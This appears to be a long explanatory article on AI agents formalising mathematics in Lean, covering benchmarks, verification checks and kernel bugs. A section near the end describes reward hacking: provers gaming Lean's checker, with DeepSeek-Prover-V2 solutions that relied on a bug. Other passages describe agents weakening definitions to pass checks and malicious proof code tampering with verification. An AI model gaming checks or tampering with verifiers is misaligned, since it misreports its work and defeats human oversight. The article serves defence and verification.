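Seven hand-picked papers are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT lecture notes. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each theorem in Lean, along with any definitions needed to state it. Another expert then reviewed the code, and the researchers also reviewed it with help from AI models.

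The model received the Lean statement and the textbook's informal proof, and had to replace every `sorry`. It could add its own definitions and lemmas, but it had no internet access and could spend at most $200 per task. A task counted as solved only if Lean accepted every proof and a separate program confirmed that the model had not altered the statement or its definitions.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 |
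| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and 59 went unsolved. Astra was the only model to solve another 66, and it missed only one task that another model solved.

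Astra's typical solution had 300 lines of Lean, excluding abandoned attempts. Across its 281 solutions, 94 per cent of that code was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and only 6 per cent was in proofs of the theorems that the experts had stated. Nearly three quarters of the solutions introduced new definitions. Astra tended to write more code for tasks that fewer models solved, with a correlation of −0.84.

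The researchers then tested the models with fewer tools on a panel of 72 tasks. With all tools available, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44. It did just as well without the library search tool, because it could still search the files directly. Without any way to run Lean, it solved 4, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1, compared with 36 to 38 when it could run Lean. In a separate test on 230 tasks, Sol had to answer in a single reply with no tools and solved 6, compared with 163 under normal conditions.

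The textbook mattered much less. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arnal and colleagues think the models already know this mathematics well. If so, compiler feedback mainly helps them turn what they know into correct Lean, and the results may be a poor guide to arguments that use ideas too new for the models to have learned.

Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used up the $200 budget. In the rest, the model gave up. The researchers made models continue if they tried to quit before spending a tenth of the budget. Astra tried to quit that early on 13 tasks and went on to solve 12 of them.

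### Why mathlib's gaps hardly show in these scores

Arnal and colleagues found little evidence that models specialize by mathematical field. This is surprising when mathlib covers some fields so much better than others. But they were comparing models with one another, and found that none was unusually good at, say, algebra and unusually bad at analysis. The fields themselves still differed in difficulty:

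| Source | Tasks | Solved by Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 |
| Partial differential equations | 8 | 8 |
| Stacks Project (algebraic geometry) | 32 | 31 |
| Lie groups and Lie algebras | 28 | 18 |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 |

The perfect score on differential equations contrasts with the Annals survey, whose team had written Lean statements for only 2 of 29 papers in that field. This is partly because textbook theorems are easier to state than new research. The 24 sources were also chosen to go beyond mathlib while staying close enough to existing foundations for an agent to make progress. None is a text on Riemannian or symplectic geometry, where those foundations are thin.

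The experts had also already written the statement and every definition it needed, which is the step that stops most Annals papers. To get a certificate for an arbitrary argument, an agent would have to write these itself, as Theo does, but AutoformBench doesn't test that.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best evidence that agents can build a large amount of missing theory. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working in parallel wrote 13 million lines of Lean, about 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents built on mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

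The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University describes as a platform where people and agents can work on parts of a proof in parallel. The platform keeps a graph linking each statement to those its proof depends on, so an agent can see what to try next. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which makes existing results easier to find and reuse.

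Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma passed one agent's review. Another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

Buzzard compiled the finished proof and confirmed that it checks. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib on a 96-core machine, and that Lean could be sluggish when moving between files even with 500 GB of memory.

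Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens, but gives no cost. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies that count by the list price of a comparable model and gets $300,000. The figure is only illustrative, since the model was internal and it leaves out input tokens. Buzzard has £1 million over five years for his own Fermat project, which also includes adding number theory to mathlib and writing a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

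### Whole books, and then everything

Other projects aim to formalize whole books. According to Hales, Josef Urban reported in January 2026 that he had formalized large parts of a standard topology textbook in two weeks, with 130,000 lines of code in a proof assistant based on set theory. In May a group at Meta formalized much of 26 mathematical textbooks in a project called ATLAS. Such work can be expensive. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues put the cost of an earlier project, which formalized a single textbook, at over $100,000.

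In November the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the entire Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports about 16 million lines of code and describes the result as a single library whose definitions and theorems anyone can import. Each Lean declaration links back to the passage it formalizes. If the library works as described, many arguments in algebraic geometry that were impractical to state in Lean a few months ago can now be stated without much new work.

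The Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Lichtman launched in September, is more ambitious still. It aims to translate "all known math into formal code", and Lichtman asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, 400,000 times the size of mathlib. At The Next Web's illustrative price, the Fermat proof cost about 2.3 cents a line. A trillion lines at that rate would cost around $23 billion, though prices will probably fall.

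### Will AI soon close the gaps?

Gaps in mathematics that is already in textbooks will probably be closed, if closing a gap means that somebody has the definitions and theorems in Lean. A shared library that people have reviewed and can build on will take longer.

The main reason for optimism is speed. Even the agents on the Fermat project underestimated how fast they could work. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one major ingredient, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Small fields can benefit too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to start a library for Banach lattices, a branch of functional analysis, and had the core theory in place within two months. More than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have since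 verified their own papers in Lean. Taylor says that AI-written Lean code was extremely poor in February and has improved dramatically since.

The sceptics include some of the people who know Lean best. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization and are generally optimistic about AI, but worry about calls to formalize as fast as possible. They warn that a badly done effort would waste resources and more likely do "lasting damage". *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso's (2026) review of their post, reports that they would rather discard poor AI-generated code and redo it, with plenty of help from AI, than clean it up. Alonso lists Tau Ceti, a library separate from mathlib, among the projects they discuss.

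Human review is the most obvious bottleneck. The Next Web reports that mathlib had around 3,000 open contributions in September 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Mathlib does not currently accept AI reviews, and human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is bad. Mathlib took about nine years to reach 2.5 million lines. At that rate, absorbing the Fermat proof would take 38 years, even without the boilerplate.

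Most of that proof probably doesn't belong in mathlib anyway. It contains about 533,000 small lemmas that are used only in the file they are in, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that mathlib would accept. The agents also proved the deep theorems only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, so the proof doesn't include the general version of Mazur's theorem. Still, Buzzard told Anthropic that the project shows AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon".

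Building on several libraries at once is harder. Suppose one project defines a unipotent matrix as one for which some power of g − 1 is zero, and another defines it as a complex matrix whose eigenvalues all equal 1. These definitions are equivalent for complex matrices, but a theorem about the first can't be applied to the second in Lean until someone proves the equivalence. This is a small job for two short definitions, but two large libraries may differ in thousands of places. Even within the Fermat project, an agent estimated that it would take about a week to remove duplicates before the whole proof could run in a single Lean environment. AutoformBench shows little about how well agents avoid this problem, because each task has its own workspace and nothing carries over to the next.

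Libraries also need maintenance. When mathlib renames a lemma or changes a definition, code that depends on it can stop compiling. Someone then has to repair the code or keep it on an old version of mathlib, which makes the code harder to combine with newer work.

AI agents may be able to do much of this maintenance too. Agents maintain and review AINTLIB, a number theory library, and continually clean up and generalize its code. All its projects share one workspace and one version of mathlib, updated daily, so any project can import results from any other. Its standard is looser, because no person has to approve each definition and unfinished work may contain `sorry`. Anyone who uses a theorem from it should first run `#print axioms` to check whether the proof depends on `sorry`.

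Someone with a single argument to check doesn't have to wait for mathlib to add the missing definitions. Definitions in a private file can support a certificate just as well if someone reads them carefully. This is often manageable. Among the AutoformBench tasks that Astra solved, the median statement depended on 22 lines of code outside mathlib, and the longest on 293. Definitions that appear only in the proof don't need the same scrutiny. For the volume problem, a person would have to read the definitions of curvature, volume and geodesic balls, but the kernel could check an agent's proof of the Bishop–Gromov inequality.

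## Confirm that the certificate proves the claim

A Lean file that compiles may prove a different theorem from the one the AI claimed. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that in around 38 of those 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

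Buzzard suggests four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page that applies them to its own Lean files, quotes all four. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? In practice, answering them takes five checks:

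| Check | What it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Read the formal statement and every new definition beneath it | A statement that means something else |
| Compile the code | A proof that fails or has an obvious gap |
| List the axioms | A `sorry` in an earlier lemma, or an extra assumption |
| Compare the result with a frozen statement | A theorem or definition that changed along the way |
| Replay the proof in an independent kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel |

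Software can do most of the last four. The first needs someone who understands the mathematics, and takes much longer when the library has gaps.

### Read the statement

Buzzard's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for n ≥ 3 no two positive nth powers add up to another nth power. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
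  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is the type of natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Take x = y = z = 0 and n = 3. Then 0³ + 0³ = 0 = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because the code only defines a statement and doesn't claim that it is true. A short proof shows that it isn't:

```lean
theorem fermat_misstated : ¬ FermatClaim := by
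  intro h
  exact h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The `intro` line assumes the statement and calls it `h`. The last line applies `h` to the exponent 3 and the three zeros, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic that contradicts `h`. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 fixes the definition.

A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the original text. If the formal statement is false, the error is fairly harmless and mostly wastes the prover's time, because nobody can get a certificate for a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A statement that is too easy is worse, since Lean will certify it and nothing in the output will look wrong.

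The extreme case is a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem needed a hypothesis that N is the smallest period of a sequence, and the Lean code required that no number below N be a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, since shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. No sequence could satisfy the hypothesis, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

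Lean also gives a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. If a theorem divides by y but omits the assumption that y is not zero, the Lean version also covers the case y = 0, where the quotient is 0 by convention. That can make the theorem false, or true only because of the convention.

The declarations above a theorem also matter, because Lean may add variables declared there to the theorem's hypotheses even though they don't appear in its own text. Jason Rute warned in the Zulip Chat Archive in December 2025 that an AI proof can look believable because of something as simple as inconsistent variables declared before the theorem, though he thought such cases had been rare so far.

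### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

Everything in the Fermat statement is already in mathlib, so a person who reads Lean can check it in a minute. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is much harder to check. One submitted to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of Lean statements, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib when Buzzard wrote in November 2026. Mathlib lacked some of the notions the statement needed, such as the cycle class map, which connects the subspaces defined by polynomial equations with the topology of the whole space.

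Another case is the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every finite simple group is on a list that includes several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. No one had formalized its proof when Browning and colleagues published their survey, but Axiom Math has since announced a formal proof. The file with the statement is in Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library, and imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files there. A reader can skip most of those lines because they don't affect what the statement means, but around 5,600 contain the essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which mathlib doesn't have.

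An expert checking a hundred lines an hour would need 56 hours for those 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In AutoformBench, by comparison, the longest statement that Astra proved depended on 293 lines outside mathlib.

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only become easier to prove. Someone still has to check the definitions for mistakes of this second kind.

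When an agent supplies its own definitions with a proof, they need stricter checking than mathlib's, which experts have already reviewed, because the agent controls both what the theorem means and how it is proved. Suppose it can't prove the volume theorem in Riemannian geometry, but can prove it for a slightly wrong definition of a geodesic ball. Lean would certify the result, and the theorem would still have the right name and look right at a glance.

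Readers can also mistake which definition the code uses, because authors can introduce their own notation in Lean and because the meaning of a symbol such as + depends on a declaration elsewhere, which Lean finds through a mechanism called type classes. Lean's manual advises anyone in doubt about a statement to investigate both the notation and the type classes. Some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that ignores custom notation.

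It helps to settle the definitions before anyone attempts the proof, and to have someone other than the prover write them. If that isn't possible, a second agent can write its own version from the textbook without seeing the first, and either agent can then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. A proof of equivalence makes a slip much less likely, although both agents may misread the textbook in the same way.

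### How often formal statements are wrong

Even careful experts get a fair number of statements wrong. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 *Annals of Mathematics* statements by hand and reviewed each in depth. They then ran three AI audits on every file, using Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again, and people checked all the findings.

For 11 of the 50 papers, the audits found mistakes in the Lean version that the human reviewers had missed. Another 7 papers themselves omitted assumptions, mostly trivial ones, without which the theorem is false. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by an expression with the factor log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, that factor is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem needs ℓ ≥ 2. For the remaining 32 papers, the audits found nothing mathematically significant.

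So 22 per cent of these statements still contained a mistake after expert review. The true figure may be a little higher, since the models could also have missed some. The team fixed the known mistakes before release and knew of no others as of October, by which time 40 of the statements had formal proofs. A formal proof shows that a statement is true, but the statement could still be weaker than the original.

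Other audits cover more statements but measure different things. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) went through miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search five benchmarks and their forks (modified copies) for common pitfalls.

| Statements | Who or what checked them | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 Annals theorems | People, then AI models | Mistakes in 11 after human review |
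| Formal Conjectures, 3,604 statements | Contributors and AI systems, continually | 511 fixes merged |
| miniF2F, 488 problems | People | Over 300 statements changed, 16 problems unprovable |
| Five benchmarks and their forks, about 10,000 problems | Programs | 4,833 warnings, 398 of them proved faults |

Only the first row gives anything like an error rate. On 2 October 2026, Browning and colleagues counted 511 fixes in Formal Conjectures, but a single fix may repair several statements or only part of one. Many of the 300 changes to miniF2F were to statements that were simpler than the original problems. The forks in the last row contain many of the same problems, so one fault can appear several times.

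An audit can also be wrong about a fault. One example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues is a linear algebra textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace U that T maps onto the whole range of T and that shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T (the vectors that T sends to zero). The Lean version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, because Lean includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace has a complement. The Lean statement differs from the textbook's only in being more general.

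*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the DeepMind collection, sorts misformalizations by where the mistake arose. The translation may be wrong even though the original text is clear. The text may omit details that experts would fill in, as the Annals papers did, or it may itself be mistaken. The paper counts 291 fixed cases, using a different count from Browning and colleagues, and at least 83 per cent of them were translation errors.

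Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a mistake of the last sort in ProverBench, another benchmark. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x gives u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The benchmark had x + u√3 instead, so even a faithful translation of the problem would be false. For n = 1, the correct formula gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The benchmark's version gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, where x² + y² − 1 is 28 and 4xy is 40.

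Trying to formalize a problem sometimes improves its informal statement. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether the values of a polynomial satisfy a certain condition infinitely often. After several attempts to write it in Lean, the problem turned out to need extra hypotheses, and the informal version now includes them.

### What automated fidelity checks can do

Some automated checks produce evidence that the kernel can confirm. A program can search for numbers that make a statement false, or try to derive a contradiction from the statement's hypotheses. Of the 4,833 warnings that Ammanamanchi and colleagues report, 398 are backed by this kind of proof. The rest are only possible faults. For example, their program warns about a division if it cannot prove that the denominator is nonzero, but the author may have guaranteed this in a way that the program doesn't recognize.

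AI provers help in the same way. DeepMind runs its prover AlphaProof on new submissions to Formal Conjectures, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove statements across the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations, since a quick solution to a famous open problem usually means that its formal statement is wrong. The repository also contains 2,144 small test statements that, like Theo's test lemmas, check that definitions behave as expected.

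A statement can pass all these checks, and be true, nontrivial and free of contradictions, but still express a different theorem from the one in the original text. To detect this, somebody has to compare the Lean code with that text. The automated way to do so is to ask a language model, whose judgment has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

Ospanov and colleagues tested how good such verdicts were in 2025. They used Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, together with the automated judge that Herald's developers had used. The judge compares a translation with the original problem. People who knew Lean then graded the same translations on the test half of miniF2F:

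| Attempts per problem | Judge's accuracy score for Herald | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |

With a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the people. With up to 128 attempts, its score almost doubled while the human score rose by only seven points, so most of the apparent improvement came from translations that the judge accepted but the people rejected. Current models are much better at both translating and judging, but anyone who keeps requesting new translations until a model approves one is still selecting for translations that the model wrongly approves.

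Such errors add up over a whole pipeline. Ospanov and colleagues note that the best translator had a reported accuracy of about 97 per cent and that Kimina Prover proved 70.8 per cent of the miniF2F statements. Together, they might have been expected to solve about 69 per cent of the problems, but the success rate was 34.8 per cent when people compared the final theorems with the original problems. Part of the drop occurred because the benchmark's simplified statements had made the prover's job easier.

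Models are more useful when they look for specific mistakes that a person can confirm. In the Annals audits, models were prompted to look for subtle errors, try special cases of the definitions, and prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. If a model reported that a theorem failed for ℓ = 1, a mathematician could verify it in a minute, whereas an answer of "faithful" alone would give them nothing to verify. With this prompt, the models found real errors in a fifth of the statements.

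### Compile the code and list the axioms

Once the statement is right, someone has to compile the proof. When Buzzard first tried this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a much larger machine. He had put the code in a sandbox, which stops a program from affecting the rest of the computer. Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile, so AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files, or interfere with Lean itself and make every later check meaningless.

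The next step is to run `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a proof depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

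The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. An axiom with an unfamiliar name may be a result the prover took from earlier work, as Theo sometimes does, or it may assume everything that makes the theorem hard to prove. Rute would not rule out an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but said that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

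Lean can also add an axiom when a proof runs a calculation as compiled code, which is faster than checking it in the kernel. The reader then has to trust Lean's entire compiler as well, and external kernels can't recheck that part of the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this feature have led Lean to accept proofs of false statements. They advise benchmark organizers to forbid the feature or carefully restrict it.

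### Compare the result with a frozen statement

After an agent has worked on a file for days, the theorem it proves may not be the one it started with. It might have added a hypothesis to make progress and never removed it, or changed a definition in another file. Rereading the statement would probably reveal the added hypothesis but might not reveal the changed definition. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, compares the finished theorem with a copy that the agent could not edit.

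The user first writes the statement, and any new definitions it uses, in a trusted file called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent's work goes in a separate solution file. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir shows the short configuration file that connects them. For the odd-number theorem, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
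  "theorem_names": ["odd_square"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can no longer interfere, it replays the proof through the kernel, rejects any axiom not on the list, and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. The last line of the configuration also turns on nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

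In December 2025, Rute thought Comparator was at best in beta. Lean's current manual recommends it for any proof that might be "malicious". The manual includes unreviewed AI-generated code in this category, even if the agent had no bad intentions.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge correctly states the intended claim. If a user copies the agent's definitions into it without reading them, the tool will confirm only that the agent proved the statement under those definitions.

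A frozen statement is most convincing if people vetted it before anyone had a proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes this process for several major results in 2026. Provers confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about six-dimensional spheres against Lean statements already in the collection. OpenAI used the collection's statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only details such as imports and notation. Statements in the collection can still contain mistakes. The one for Erdős Problem 124 accidentally included an extra hypothesis, though the AI proof did not need it.

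### Replay the proof in another kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel and did not disprove the conjecture.

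De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on part of certain complicated definitions. Someone who sent it such a definition without going through the part of Lean that normally processes code could get the kernel to accept a proof of anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

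A second kernel should have caught this, but a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges, the Lean bug was exploitable even through Comparator, so users who need protection against malicious proofs should also update nanoda. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from it.

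Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against Lean's design. Lean stores every proof as a large object so that other kernels can recheck it. In Isabelle, which Paulson created, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can produce a theorem, so the proof doesn't have to be stored. Paulson argued that storing proofs is a constant burden and that the backup check can fail too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

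This criticism is fair about the Collatz proof, but counterevidence appeared within two days. De Moura reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, so Paulson could still say that no independent checker had saved anyone from accepting a false theorem in ordinary use. But the results do show that the two kernels usually fail in different places, which is the reason for having both.

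Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Paulson mentions some in Isabelle, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries across Lean and other proof assistants in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of the Lean bugs a few days before the Collatz proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), this bug did not affect Comparator, because exploiting it required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel.

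Users now have better defences. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and the kernel can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

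The guarantee still depends on other software. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the new version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it affected both languages.

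All these kernels implement roughly the same logic, so they would not help if that logic were inconsistent. An inconsistency is unlikely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate between a type theory much like Lean's and ordinary set theory with some additional infinite sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore produce one in a form of set theory that most mathematicians are comfortable with.

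Size may be the more practical limit. Besides the Fermat proof, de Moura mentions a repository of over 50 million lines for a single theorem, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He says the current approach to external kernels does not scale to this size. Until that changes, the largest AI proofs will be the hardest to recheck independently, and they are also the ones people are least able to read.

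### Provers that learn to fool the checker

People have directed AI systems to find kernel bugs, but as of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. A model can also learn to exploit a flaw through training, without planning to. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from its checker without doing the intended task. If developers reward a prover whenever Lean reports success, training will favour anything that produces that report.

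Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean. A command that suggests possible next steps could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three of the benchmark solutions claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. The usual warning about missing proofs did not appear, but a second check of the finished theorem would have exposed the problem because the bug was outside the kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

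*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Meituan's paper on a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters, describes a "legality" check used in training to catch proofs that compile but should not be rewarded. A separate program parses the original statement and the submitted code, then compares their structure. It can reject a proof if the model has altered the theorem, changed its conditions or added an axiom. The training system also uses another language model to filter out translations into Lean that change a problem's meaning.

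The structural comparison does much the same job as Comparator, and it works only because it has a fixed original to compare with. If a model translates the problem, supplies the definitions and writes the proof, a developer can keep only the ordinary-language text fixed. The reward then depends on how a model rates the translation, no matter how many kernels check the proof.

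## Separate what can be formalised from what cannot in other sciences

Mathematicians could state nearly every claim discussed so far exactly on paper, even if nobody had written it in Lean. Claims in physics, chemistry or medicine are often less exact, and many depend on measurements. Someone who wants a certificate for such a claim may find that Lean lacks definitions that somebody could write, that the field has no exact definition, or that the claim depends on observations. Time and money can reliably fix only the first of these problems.

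### Three obstacles

Physical units are a simple case of missing definitions. Mathlib's real numbers have no units, so stating in Lean that a car travels 100 metres in 8 seconds requires extra definitions. *Lean4Physics* (2025) describes a library built for stating college physics problems in Lean, with unit systems and rules for calculating with physical quantities and differentiating them. Building the library took only labour because everyone already agrees on what a metre per second is.

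More labour of this kind would not be enough to formalise much of quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles and forces. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Lean has no definition of a quantum field theory yet, and many of these theories have no rigorous definition on paper to copy. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) discusses one of them, N=2 super Yang–Mills theory. Physicists are confident that they know exactly how it behaves at low energies, thanks to a result called the Seiberg–Witten solution. But nobody has rigorously defined the theory, so nobody can state in Lean that the solution describes it. Funders could pay for research into a definition, but that research might not produce one.

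A formal proof alone can't establish how long a particular cup of coffee takes to cool. Temperature and time have exact definitions, and Lean can prove what follows from a law of cooling. But someone has to measure the coffee's temperature as it cools to find out whether it obeys that law. Money helps here too, but it pays for an experiment rather than for formalisation.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate three questions about any formal proof in physics: whether it establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physical argument, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. A proof assistant can check only the first. They think formalisation could even do harm in a field like history, where events have too many causes to model, because a certificate would make a conclusion look more trustworthy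 than it is.

### Lean libraries outside pure mathematics

The main physics library is Physlib, which combines two earlier projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. By *TheoremGraph*'s count, it is about a fortieth the size of mathlib. Krippendorf and colleagues, one of whom started Physlib and helps maintain it, report that it covers basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. It has no single set of axioms for all of physics. Contributors can start from whatever equations or assumptions a calculation needs and connect the pieces later.

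Reservoir lists three parts of Physlib. The core library has strict review, PhyslibAlpha has lighter review so that it can take large contributions from people or AI, and the quantum information code still follows its own conventions. Someone who finds a definition there should therefore check which part it comes from.

Even a small library can expose mistakes. A widely cited paper from 2006 gave a stability condition for a model with two Higgs fields, and Tooby-Smith's work in Lean showed that the condition misses some edge cases. But Krippendorf and colleagues point out that a theorem may be named after a physical law when its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the law. Lean will certify such a theorem even though nobody has derived the law.

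*CSLib*, the computer science library, is meant to support both theorems and verified programs, but its developers describe the existing base of computer science in Lean as "currently quite limited". *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a narrower library, gives a better idea of what is missing. It covers language generation in the limit, a young topic in learning theory. In this setting, an algorithm sees example strings from an unknown language, one after another, and must eventually produce only new strings from that language.

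The library has 124,275 lines of Lean and covers 30 papers on this topic. Li and Zhang list 405 claims from those papers:

| Coverage in Lean | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 217 |
| Partial | 82 |
| None | 106 |

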